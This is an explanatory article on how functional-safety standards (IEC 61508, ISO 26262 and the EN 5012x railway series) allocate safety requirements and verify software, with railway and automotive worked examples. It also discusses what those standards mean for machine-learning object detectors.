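# Applying the functional-safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 to machine-learning components

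## What do functional-safety standards ask for, and what is a learned component?

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and programmable parts working correctly. It covers a computer that applies a train's brakes, for example, but not a fence beside the track, even though the fence also makes the railway safer. The standards set out how engineers decide which protective functions a train, a car or a chemical plant needs, how dependable each one has to be, and what evidence must exist before anyone relies on it.

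The field grew out of concerns about software, which began to replace hardwired relays in industrial protection systems in the 1980s. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists the objections engineers raised to programmable controllers. They found software logic less transparent than relay wiring, a fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it, and there was no accepted practice for developing safety-critical code. The industry responded with the standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998. Machine learning (ML) now faces much the same objections.

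### A train that must brake for an obstacle

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces an international report on AI and functional safety, includes the following definitions from IEC 61508. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. If a train is approaching a tree that has fallen across the line, the moving train is the hazard and its approach towards the tree is the hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

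A safety function is something a system must do to reach or keep a safe state in respect of one specific hazardous event. For the tree, the function is to detect the obstacle and apply the emergency brake early enough, and the safe state is a train at a standstill. (Standing still is not safe against every hazard. A fire in a tunnel is the obvious exception, which is why the definition ties the safe state to a particular event.)

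At this stage, analysts don't need to know how the train will detect anything. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the second part of the European railway standard EN 50126, advises them to treat the system as a black box where they can and to look for hazards only at its boundary. Its example is "unintentional train motion", which can lead to a collision on the open line or to a passenger's fall at a platform. Designers consider cameras and neural networks later, as ways to meet a requirement that already exists.

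*An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* (Fowler and Graebner, 2023) works through the example of an imaginary metro in which automatic train protection continuously compares the train's speed with the safe limit and triggers the emergency brake if the train goes too fast. Conventional train protection does not detect obstacles such as trees, so a driver in the front cab watches the track ahead. Without a driver, a machine would have to do this.

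Fowler and Graebner also separate three things that determine how much risk a protective system removes: what it can do when it works perfectly, the chance that it does nothing when needed, and the chance that it does something wrong, such as braking for no reason. The first sets a ceiling on the risk reduction. They criticize past safety assessments for focusing too much on reliability and too little on this ceiling. The criticism applies strongly to learned detectors. A camera system that never breaks down still removes too little risk if it cannot make out a grey boulder in fog.

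### Two kinds of failure

A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance, such as when a relay contact corrodes or a solder joint cracks. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but the failure rate may well be predictable, according to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, so engineers can calculate probabilities.

A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operating procedure. It can be eliminated only by changing the design or whatever else contained the mistake. For example, if a programmer writes the braking-distance calculation for dry rails and forgets about wet leaves, every train that runs the program will overrun whenever there are wet leaves on the rails.

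Software has only this second kind of failure, because a program does not wear out. Two copies of a program produce the same output from the same inputs and internal state, so adding a second computer with the same program protects against a broken computer but not against the forgotten leaves. An ageing memory chip can corrupt a program, but that is a hardware failure. Software failures can still look random because the conditions that trigger them occur irregularly, and engineers have long argued over whether that justifies quoting a failure rate for software.

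Random and systematic failures call for different defences. The British safety regulator, HSE, lists reliable hardware, redundancy, and tests that reveal faults as defences against random failures. For systematic failures, it lists a properly managed development process, independence between protective systems, and diversity, meaning that different systems do the same job by different means. The failures of a trained model with fixed weights are systematic, because the model repeats the same mistake when given the same image.

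### The family of standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard. It is published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), though it is often mistakenly called "ISO 61508". It has seven parts, and anyone claiming compliance must follow the first four; Part 3 covers software. Manufacturers use it directly for products that serve several industries, and committees use it as the template for sector-specific standards. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists its expected publication as early 2027.

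European railways work with three relatives of IEC 61508:

- EN 50126 covers the overall process, from the first hazard analysis to acceptance.
- EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems, including their hardware.
- EN 50716 covers software. It replaced EN 50128 in 2023, and much of the literature still cites the older number.

The IEC publishes international counterparts to the European railway standards. One of them, *Railway applications* (2025), corresponds to the second part of EN 50126 and states that a railway system complying with the set needs no further evaluation against IEC 61508. EN 50126 contains a similar statement. Fowler and Graebner doubt that statement, having found no evidence that it holds for today's increasingly automated railways. They invited readers to show them where the railway standards meet the requirements they had in mind.

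ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Its first edition covered passenger cars up to 3,500 kg, and the second, from 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. One companion document, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, and another, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles.

### How dependable is dependable enough?

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The grade attaches to a function, such as braking for an obstacle, and not to a whole train or computer. Each level corresponds to a band of permitted failure, and the unit depends on how often the function has to act. If demands come less than once a year on average, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when something calls upon it. If they come more often, or if the function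 works continuously, the measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the bands:

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

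To illustrate the left-hand column with invented figures, suppose each train meets a dangerous obstacle once in two years, and its detection and braking function has a PFD of 10⁻³, the best value in the SIL 2 band. Each train would then hit an obstacle about once in 2,000 years, and a fleet of 500 such trains would have a collision about every four years. In the right-hand column, a continuous SIL 4 function must average fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,400 years, of uninterrupted running.

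According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate, while many railway signalling functions meet it. Human operators fall far short of SIL 4. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to act correctly one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best if the designers have taken exceptional care. These figures are for plant operators, not train drivers. By the bands in the table, the typical figure falls just short of SIL 1, and the better one is within SIL 1, at the border with SIL 2.

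Standards use SILs as well as numerical failure targets because, as Lundteigen points out, calculated failure probabilities do not account for every type of failure and give engineers little guidance on how to write software. A SIL therefore also sets requirements for architecture, methods, tools and procedures, which get stricter at higher levels. For software, these requirements are most of what a SIL means in practice. A team claiming SIL 3 shows that it used the methods prescribed for that level, rather than measuring whether the program fails less than once in ten million hours.

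ISO 26262 reaches its grades by another route. The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) runs from A to D, with D the strictest, and a result of QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality procedures suffice. Analysts judge three things about a hazard in a given driving situation:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E1, a situation of very low probability, to E4, one of high probability.
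- Controllability runs from C1, where the people involved can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they can hardly avoid it or cannot.

The grades below come from the first-edition table reproduced in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018). Each cell gives the grades for C1, C2 and C3 in that order.

| Exposure | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
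| E1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| E3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4 | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

A total of 10 across the three class numbers gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

In work for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, Becker and colleagues applied the table to a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. One hazard was that the system steers too little and the car leaves the road. At motorway speed, with a driver who has stopped paying attention, they judged the crash possibly fatal (S3), the situation common (E4) and the outcome close to uncontrollable (C3), which gives ASIL D. With an attentive driver, they rated the same hazard ASIL B. They found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for cars that drive themselves with no human fallback, so they assumed C3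 throughout. Automation can therefore raise a function's ASIL even when the physical danger is unchanged, because no driver is left to correct the error.

### Down one side of the V and up the other

Engineers usually draw the development process as a V, with increasingly detailed requirements going down the left side and verification going up the right. In Lundteigen's version for software, the left side runs from the software safety requirements through the architecture and the system design to the design of individual modules, with the code at the bottom. Going up the right side, testers check individual modules, then modules working together, then the complete software, and then the whole installation.

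Verification means checking that a part meets its requirements. Validation means checking that the finished system is safe in its intended use, and it can catch errors in the requirements that verification will miss.

The V-model depends on refining requirements step by step into a detailed design, which Lundteigen illustrates with a chemical reactor. The top-level requirement is that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. The architecture then specifies the safety controller that runs the shutdown logic, and the detailed design specifies the pressure sensor and the input channel it connects to. This leaves very little for the programmer to interpret, and a tester can check each line of the design against the program.

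### A component that learns from examples

The same descent cannot be completed for "detect a person on the track". A designer can name the camera and the computer, but cannot write down which patterns of pixels make up a person in every posture, coat and light. An object detector is a program that learns from examples instead. It takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "vehicle" and a confidence score.

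To make a detector, engineers collect a large number of images, and people mark the objects in them with boxes. These labelled images are the training data. The detector is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on the images, compares its boxes with the human ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a study of ML in the Swedish car industry, reports that an advanced network of that time could have up to hundreds of millions of weights. No engineer chose any of them individually, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading them about what the detector will do with a given image.

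Because a network can do well on images it has effectively memorised, engineers keep back a separate collection, the test set, and measure performance on that. A box counts as correct if it carries the right label and overlaps the human-drawn box closely enough. A false negative is an object that the detector missed. A false positive is a box where there is no such object. Two ratios summarise the counts:

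- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found: correct detections divided by correct detections plus false negatives.
- Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that were right: correct detections divided by correct detections plus false positives.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people on or near tracks. The detector finds 980 of them and draws another 70 boxes around signal posts and shadows. Its recall is 98% and its precision is 980 out of 1,050, or about 93%. Engineers can trade one for the other by changing how confident the detector must be before it reports a box. A false negative can cause a collision, and a false positive can cause an emergency stop for a shadow, which delays the line and may throw standing passengers off their feet.

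Recall and PFD measure different things. Recall is the fraction of objects detected in an assembled set of pictures, whereas PFD is the probability of failure during a real approach to an obstacle, when the camera takes many pictures that closely resemble one another. A recall of 98% therefore does not establish a PFD of 2 × 10⁻², which would be SIL 1.

Recall also holds only for conditions like those in the test set. Engineers therefore specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, including the lines or roads, weather, light and maximum speed. If the ODD includes snow and the test set has none, the 98% figure does not measure recall in snow. Training data can have the same kind of gap, and the report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted states that a model is incorrect if its training data leaves out important cases. Borg and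 colleagues added that nobody at the time could predict when a network would fail to generalise from its examples.

The older standards were written for functions that engineers specified before building them. With a detector, much of the specification comes from the data. Can engineers still assign such a component a safety requirement and an integrity level on the design side of the V-model, then show on the testing side that it meets the requirement? If not, what else in the train or car could meet it?

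## How is a safety requirement passed down from a hazard to a piece of software?

A safety requirement starts with an accident to prevent and ends as an instruction a programmer can implement. Railway and car engineers take different steps in between. The railway method is easier to follow because it keeps a numerical target through most of those steps.

### From a hazard to a tolerable rate

*Railway Applications*, the second part of EN 50126, draws the process as an hourglass. In the upper half, the railway operator studies the whole railway, identifies hazards and decides which risks are acceptable. In the lower half, the supplier of a technical system looks for the causes of those hazards in its own design and controls them. The waist is the specification that passes between them, which lists the hazards and the safety requirements for each.

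A hazard at one level is a cause at the level above. In the standard's example, a train passes a signal at danger and enters another train's route. At the level of the train, the hazard is a braking distance that is too long. One level down, the cause is a driver who braked late or not at all. Analysts look for causes in this way at each level. If the supplier finds a new hazard while doing this, or needs a new operating rule to meet a requirement, somebody has to revise the risk assessment.

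Under European law, a company can justify a risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing its system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly (Jovicic, 2017, *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems*). An explicit estimate may be qualitative or numerical. A numerical estimate leads to a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest frequency at which the hazard may occur.

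This example uses invented figures for an automatic level crossing, where the hazard is that a train arrives without any warning to road users. The operator tolerates at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour from this cause at one crossing. Some missed warnings don't end in a collision, because the road may be empty or a motorist may see the train in time. If one missed warning in ten does, the tolerable hazard rate is 2 × 10⁻⁹ divided by 0.1, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is about once in 5,700 years for each crossing.

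European law also sets targets for electronic systems, so the company does not have to do this calculation. The targets are 10⁻⁹ per hour for a failure that could directly kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ per hour for one that would typically affect very few.

### Dividing the rate between functions

The supplier then chooses an architecture and divides the rate among its functions. At the crossing, one function detects the approaching train and another warns road users. The hazard occurs if either fails, so the two failure rates add, and the supplier can allow each function 10⁻⁸ per hour. The railway standards call this share a tolerable functional failure rate. It determines the function's SIL, and 10⁻⁸ per hour is at the strict end of the SIL 3 band.

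Engineers use the SIL table only to find the SIL from a failure rate. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), guidance for the railway industry, warns against working backwards from a SIL to a failure rate. If a customer has specified only "SIL 2", with no rate, any numerical demonstration should use the strictest rate in the band, 10⁻⁷ per hour.

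Next, suppose the supplier uses two independent channels to detect trains. One is an axle counter, which counts wheels passing a sensor. The other is a track circuit, in which the train's wheels complete an electrical connection between the rails. The warning starts if either channel detects a train, so detection fails only when both have failed. Assume each channel has a dangerous failure rate λ of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 23 years. Assume also that a weekly test reveals any fault, so no fault lasts longer than T = 168 hours.

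In any given hour, the first channel fails with probability λ. The second then fails before the next test with a probability of at most λT. Since either channel can be the first to go, the combined rate is at most

2 × λ² × T = 2 × (5 × 10⁻⁶)² × 168 ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which is within the limit of 10⁻⁸ and leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the device that combines the two signals. Two fairly ordinary detectors have met a demanding target.

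The calculation covers only failures that have a rate. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would put each channel in the SIL 1 band, but Abbott Risk Consulting's list of generally accepted combinations is stricter. It allows a SIL 3 function to consist of two SIL 2 channels, or a SIL 3 channel with a SIL 1 backup. A SIL 4 function may consist of two SIL 3 channels, or a SIL 4 channel with a SIL 2 backup. The channels must be physically separate and use different design principles, and the device that combines them must meet the SIL required of the whole function. The detectors therefore need SIL 2 software. Testing them daily would let the hardware fail more often without exceeding the limit, but it would not help with the software, because checking for dead sensors does not uncover programming mistakes.

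Two copies of one channel do not justify a lower SIL either. *Railway Applications*, CENELEC's 2007 report on allocating integrity levels (withdrawn in 2018), makes this clear by dividing the supplier's work into two stages. In the first, the supplier divides the hazard rate among functions, which must be functionally independent, and reads off a SIL for each. In the second, the supplier divides each function's failure rate among pieces of equipment. These need only be physically independent, so two identical computers qualify, but each piece of equipment keeps the function's SIL, which normally becomes the SIL of the software as well.

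One real example is the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed and commands the brakes if the train goes too fast or too far. *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), by the signalling manufacturers' group UNISIG, starts from one core hazard, which is that the train exceeds the safe speed or distance given to ETCS. It limits the rate of this hazard to 10⁻⁹ per hour for the equipment on the train and another 10⁻⁹ per hour for the trackside equipment the train meets. Two thirds of each allowance go to the functions and one third to the transmission of messages between train and track.

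The division continues down to individual devices. ETCS trains read their position from balises, transponders fixed between the rails. A group of at least two balises may become undetectable no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour. UNISIG uses this limit to derive one for a single balise, which must be unavailable for less than 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, or about ten minutes a year. A balise manufacturer can work to that figure without studying train collisions.

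### Hardware gets a rate, software gets a level

In the last step of the chain, engineers treat hardware and software differently. This step matters more than any other for learned components. Jovicic points out that EN 50129 treats systematic failures as impossible to quantify, so the numerical target applies only to random hardware failures. Software, whose failures are all systematic, has to meet the requirements of its SIL instead. A company has to meet both the numerical target and the SIL requirements. Under European law, meeting the target alone does not make the risk acceptable.

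Abbott Risk Consulting gives the example of a train-door interlock, which controls when the doors may open and when the train may draw power to move. The interlock must meet SIL 4. The team draws a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a dangerous one, and calculates that the hardware fails dangerously at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. For the software, the team selects and applies methods from the railway software standard's list for SIL 4 instead of calculating a failure rate, and it keeps evidence of the work and of the competence of the people who did it.

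In the fault tree, the team enters zero for the probability of software failure to leave software out of the calculation, not because they believe the figure. This can mislead when the software also protects against other failures, because the calculated hazard rate may then also be zero. Some railway engineers instead enter the highest failure rate in the SIL's band. The software standard does not support this practice, but Abbott Risk Consulting considers it reasonable if test results back it up.

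As with software, UNISIG sets no error rate for preparing the data that ETCS relies on, such as track gradients, speed limits and data about each train. Instead, it requires a process "of a quality that is appropriate to the required safety level" and asks for a detailed examination of where errors could enter. It also sets no rate for deliberate attacks on the radio link, because nobody can estimate how often they will happen. Conventional railway engineering therefore already uses data that determine how a system behaves, and it controls them through the process that produces them.

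However, following a process does not guarantee a particular level of safety. Abbott Risk Consulting notes that a system developed to SIL 2 may perform as safely as expected of SIL 4, and that the reverse can also happen.

### Cars: from a safety goal to a line of code

ISO 26262 begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which the car maker lists the ways a vehicle system can malfunction, combines each with driving situations, and grades the results by severity, exposure and controllability. This analysis has a narrower scope than its railway equivalent. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) quotes the standard's definition of a hazard, which covers only harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". The paper recommends a broader definition, since a driver who stops watching the road because the steering assistance works so well may cause a crash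 without any malfunction.

For each hazardous event that receives an ASIL, the car maker writes a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the vehicle that names no technology. Electric power steering is a good conventional example. A motor adds to the driver's effort at the wheel. If it pushes hard when nobody asked it to, the car can swerve into oncoming traffic. That is potentially fatal (S3), can happen on any drive (E4), and leaves the driver little chance to correct it (C3), so the grade is ASIL D. The requirement then descends in four steps, shown here with invented figures:

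1. **Safety goal (ASIL D).** The steering system shall not apply a dangerous torque that the driver has not requested. Tests show that the car stays in its lane if the torque disappears within 50 milliseconds.
2. **Functional safety concept.** The system shall detect excessive torque and switch off the motor within 50 milliseconds. The driver can then still steer by muscle power, which is the safe state.
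3. **Technical safety concept.** A monitoring processor shall detect the excess within 20 milliseconds, and a relay shall cut the motor's current within a further 10.
4. **Software safety requirement.** Every 5 milliseconds, the program shall compare the measured motor current with the maximum allowed for the present speed and the driver's own torque. After three successive excesses, it shall open the relay.

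The functional safety concept describes what the system must do, and the technical safety concept assigns that work to particular hardware and software. If a fault occurs just after one check, the third check after it comes 15 milliseconds later, and the calculation then has 5 milliseconds. The relay takes another 10, for a total of at most 30 milliseconds, well within the 50-millisecond limit.

Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the safety goal above it. For software, the ASIL determines how strongly ISO 26262 recommends each development method. Salay and colleagues reproduce the standard's list of ways to handle errors in a software architecture. Running independent software in parallel, for instance, is highly recommended for ASIL D, recommended for ASIL C, and neither recommended nor discouraged for A and B.

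ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for hardware. For an ASIL D safety goal, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ violations per hour from random hardware failures. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, that permits up to three violations a year across the fleet. The target for ASIL C is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the standard recommends the same figure for ASIL B. For ASIL D, at least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware must also come from faults that cannot violate the goal directly, either because they are harmless in themselves or because a safety mechanism handles them.

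### Splitting a grade between two elements

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between two independent elements and develop each to a lower grade. It calls this ASIL decomposition, and permits these pairs:

| Original grade | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, D + QM |
| C | B + A, C + QM |
| B | A + A, B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

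If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the grades in every pair add up to the original grade. Engineers write the original grade in brackets after the new one, so each half of an evenly split ASIL D requirement becomes B(D). They may also split a requirement again, such as C(D) into B(D) and A(D).

Each element must be able to meet the original requirement without the other. In the steering system, the main controller could limit the torque it commands, while the monitoring processor checks the motor current and can open the relay. Either one prevents the dangerous torque, so the car maker could develop both to B(D). It could also develop the main controller to QM(D) and the monitor to the full ASIL D. The second option appeals to anyone who wants a learned component in the main path, because the safety requirement then depends on conventional software.

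The two elements must also be independent. A failure in one must not spread to the other, which ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference. The main controller's program could interfere by overwriting the monitor's memory, using up its processor time or sending it corrupted messages. A single cause must also not be able to disable both elements. If both read the same torque sensor, one wrong reading makes both fail, so the split is invalid.

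When programs of different grades share a processor but do not back each other up, freedom from interference is enough. Without it, every program must meet the highest grade among them. Railway engineers have used memory protection to justify similar sharing, although Abbott Risk Consulting finds no support for this in EN 50126.

Splitting the grade changes how engineers develop the two elements, but the complete steering system must still meet the hardware target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ violations per hour. They must still integrate and test the two elements together to ASIL D.

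IEC 61508 has a similar rule. It grades an element's protection against systematic failures by its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. An SC 2 element is good enough in this respect for a SIL 2 function. Two sufficiently independent SC 2 elements can together claim SC 3, provided that a systematic fault in one cannot defeat the safety function without a second fault in the other. Engineers can claim this one-level gain only once, so they cannot combine four SC 1 elements to reach SC 3. Abbott Risk Consulting overlooks this rule, which is in Part 2 of the 2010 edition, when it states that IEC 61508 has no process for building one SIL from components of lower SILs.

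The rules differ in how many levels can be gained by combining independent elements. Two equal elements gain one level under IEC 61508 and in Abbott Risk Consulting's railway list, but under ISO 26262 two ASIL B elements can satisfy ASIL D, which is two levels higher. UNISIG also suggests a two-level gain in one case. It requires at least SIL 2 for a train's length and for the confirmation that no carriage has come loose, and suggests that the confirmed length can be good enough for SIL 4 if the two are acquired fully independently. No calculation can settle which rule is right, because systematic failures have no rates to multiply, so the rules rest on committees' judgments of how much independence is worth.

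### Where the two chains differ

| | Railway | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards considered | Any condition that can lead to an accident | Malfunctions of the vehicle's systems |
| Who sets the top requirement | Usually the railway operator | The car maker |
| Top requirement | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour | Safety goal with an ASIL |
| What passes down | A share of the rate, then a SIL for each function | The ASIL, inherited by each requirement |
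| Hardware target | The function's share of the rate, divided further | A fixed rate for each ASIL |
| Software target | SIL | ASIL |
| Human driver | Part of the accident analysis | Part of the grade, as controllability |

The railway chain records how often the operator will tolerate a hazard, so an investigator can later compare that figure with operating experience. An ASIL ranks hazards against each other without such a figure, and engineers don't introduce a failure rate until they design the hardware.

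IEC 61508 developed around a different layout, in which a separate safety system monitors a machine or chemical process and shuts it down when necessary. The safety system's function is simple to state, for example "turn off". Abbott Risk Consulting observes that railways often combine control and protection in one system, which makes IEC 61508 awkward to apply to them directly.

### What the chain assumes

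In both industries, the chain depends on requirements that engineers can write out completely. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) includes the November 2024 draft of the next EN 50129, which defines a function as an action with "a defined output in response to a defined input". The steering monitor fits this definition because its requirement determines, for every combination of current, speed and driver's torque, whether the relay should open. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, find that ISO 26262 relies on the same assumption, that engineers can specify a component's behaviour fully and verify each refinement against the specification above it.

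The smaller requirements must also add up to the larger one. Let R be the safety goal, r₁ to rₙ the requirements on the parts, and C the conditions in which the system operates. The chain is sound if

r₁ and r₂ and … and rₙ and C together imply R.

For the steering system, we can check that the parts' requirements together imply the system's requirement by adding up a few times in milliseconds. Because of this implication, different companies can build the sensor, the processor and the relay, and each can show that it has met its own requirement without seeing the others' designs. An assessor can also trace any line of the program back to the hazard of the car swerving.

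The conditions C are easy to forget. UNISIG's rates assume, among other things, that a high-speed train covers 260 km in an hour and a conventional one 80 km, and that a train starts a new journey about twice an hour. If a line differs significantly from these assumptions, the hazard rate may exceed its limit even though all the equipment meets its requirements. Somebody then has to repeat the analysis for that line.

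Finally, the chain uses rigorous development in place of a measured failure rate. This is plausible for conventional software because the prescribed methods target known human mistakes, such as misreading a requirement, overlooking a case or writing code that a colleague cannot follow. But meeting a SIL or ASIL does not correct a requirement that was wrong from the start. If the 50 milliseconds in the steering example should have been 20, a team could follow every ASIL D method and still deliver a system that reacts too late.

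## How is software verified from the unit to the whole system?

Once the code exists, engineers work back up the V, checking what they built at each level against the document that specified it. Under the railway software standard EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, 2023), engineers write each test specification during the matching design phase, so the expected results come from the design and not from the code.

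| Step | What engineers examine | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Review and static analysis | The source code, without running it | The component's design and the coding rules |
| Unit test | One component | The component's design |
| Software integration test | Several components together | The architecture, design and interfaces |
| Software/hardware integration test | The program on its real computer | Hardware interfaces, time limits and required reactions to hardware faults |
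| Overall software test | The complete program | The software requirements |
| Validation | The finished system in the train or car | The safety requirements for the whole system and its intended use |

The steering monitor described earlier, which opens a relay after three successive readings of excessive motor current, would pass through all six steps. A reviewer reads the code against its design, and a static-analysis tool searches for mistakes such as using a variable before giving it a value. In the unit test, a tester feeds in made-up current readings and checks that the relay command changes at the third excessive reading and not at the second. The software integration test connects the monitor to the function that reads the sensor, and may reveal that one works in amps and the other in milliamps. On the real processor, testers measure whether the check runs every 5 milliseconds, and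 they unplug the sensor to see what happens. The overall software test then runs the complete program against every software requirement. Finally, a test driver on a closed track experiences a sudden false torque while engineers record whether the car stays in its lane, which is the only one of these tests likely to show that the 50-millisecond limit was wrong.

Much of this testing uses simulated signals. EN 50716 requires the team to show that these do not differ from the signals in real operation. If they differ, the team must work out which tests to repeat in the real environment.

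### How much of the code have the tests exercised?

Testers derive their cases from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those cases exercised. Suppose the monitor has this requirement: while the motor is on, open the relay after three successive excesses, or as soon as the current sensor reports a fault. The code could be:

```
1  command = KEEP_CLOSED
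2  if (excesses >= 3 or current_sensor_fault) and motor_on:
3      command = OPEN
4  return command
```

Line 2 is a decision made up of three conditions. Four tests are enough for all the usual measures of coverage:

| Test | Three excesses? | Sensor fault? | Motor on? | Expected command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Keep closed |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
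| 4 | Yes | No | No | Keep closed |

- **Statement coverage** requires the tests to run every line. Test 1 does this alone.
- **Branch coverage** requires every decision to come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 together do this.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the number of excesses, tests 2 and 3 only in the sensor fault, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the motor is on. In each pair the command changes, so the four tests achieve MC/DC.

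Suppose the programmer typed the wrong sensor's name in line 2. Branch coverage is complete, and tests 1 and 2 still pass because no sensor is faulty in either. Test 3 fails and exposes the mistake.

Testing all combinations of three conditions takes eight tests. With ten independent conditions it takes 1,024, while modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) can take as few as 11. ISO 26262 highly recommends branch coverage from ASIL B upwards and MC/DC only for ASIL D.

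When no test reaches a line of code, somebody has to find out why. The testers may have overlooked a requirement, or the programmer may have added a function that nobody asked for. The line may be impossible to reach, or it may run only after a hardware fault that is hard to produce in a test. Coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the sensor fault, the tests could still cover all the existing code. Only a test derived from the requirement would find the omission, so EN 50716 also asks for traceability from each requirement to its tests.

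### Tables of techniques

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods that the software part of ISO 26262 grades by ASIL, from coding guidelines to tests of the complete software. EN 50716 also has tables of graded methods, and the following rows come from its table for analysing and testing components. "Basic Integrity" is the standard's lowest grade, below SIL 1.

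| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | – | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis | – | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Running the program in tests | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Code coverage | – | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

A dash means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique. The standard also grades some techniques "not recommended", such as backward recovery, in which a program that detects an error returns to an earlier saved state and resumes from there.

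Teams have to use a technique only if it is graded "mandatory". A team that omits a highly recommended technique must write down why its alternative is good enough, and a team that uses one graded "not recommended" must justify that too. Developers may also use a technique that is not in the tables if they can show that it is effective and suitable for the purpose. For some tasks, the standard lists approved combinations of techniques. If the team uses one, the assessor has to accept the choice and checks only that the team applied it correctly. If the team uses a different combination, it has to persuade the assessor to accept it.

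ISO 26262 has no "mandatory" or "not recommended" grades in its method tables, but here too developers are expected to justify departures. Neither industry therefore automatically excludes a new method, but it is difficult to show that the new method does the same job as the one it replaces.

### Who checks whom

A programmer who misread a requirement will probably misread it again when writing the test. EN 50716 therefore forbids people, from SIL 1 upwards, to test a component that they specified, designed or programmed, although they may test a colleague's. To guard against commercial pressure, the validator, who authorises the release of the software, may not be the project manager at any integrity level, and at SIL 3 and 4 may not report to the project manager either.

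From SIL 1 upwards, a project must also have an assessor who is organisationally independent of everyone in it. The assessor may work for the supplier, the customer or a third party. Assessors can read all the project's documents, watch tests and ask for more. They also judge whether the staff are competent and whether the chosen techniques suit the integrity level. CENELEC's 2024 draft of EN 50129 defines independence broadly, as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". ISO 26262 also requires more independence for higher ASILs.

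### The safety case

The evidence from both sides of the V comes together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The 2018 edition of EN 50129, another standard titled *Railway Applications*, requires evidence of quality management, of safety management, and of functional and technical safety. It arranges the safety case in six parts:

1. A definition of the system, including the exact versions of its documents.
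2. A quality management report.
3. A safety management report.
4. A technical safety report.
5. The safety cases of other systems on which this one depends.
6. A conclusion that argues that the system is adequately safe under stated conditions.

The technical safety report contains most of the engineering. It must first show that the system works correctly when nothing is broken, and this part includes the software validation results. It must then show that the system meets its numerical target despite random hardware faults, and describe the defences against systematic faults that may remain after development. It also covers external influences such as weather, vibration and electrical interference. The standard does not guarantee safety outside the specified range.

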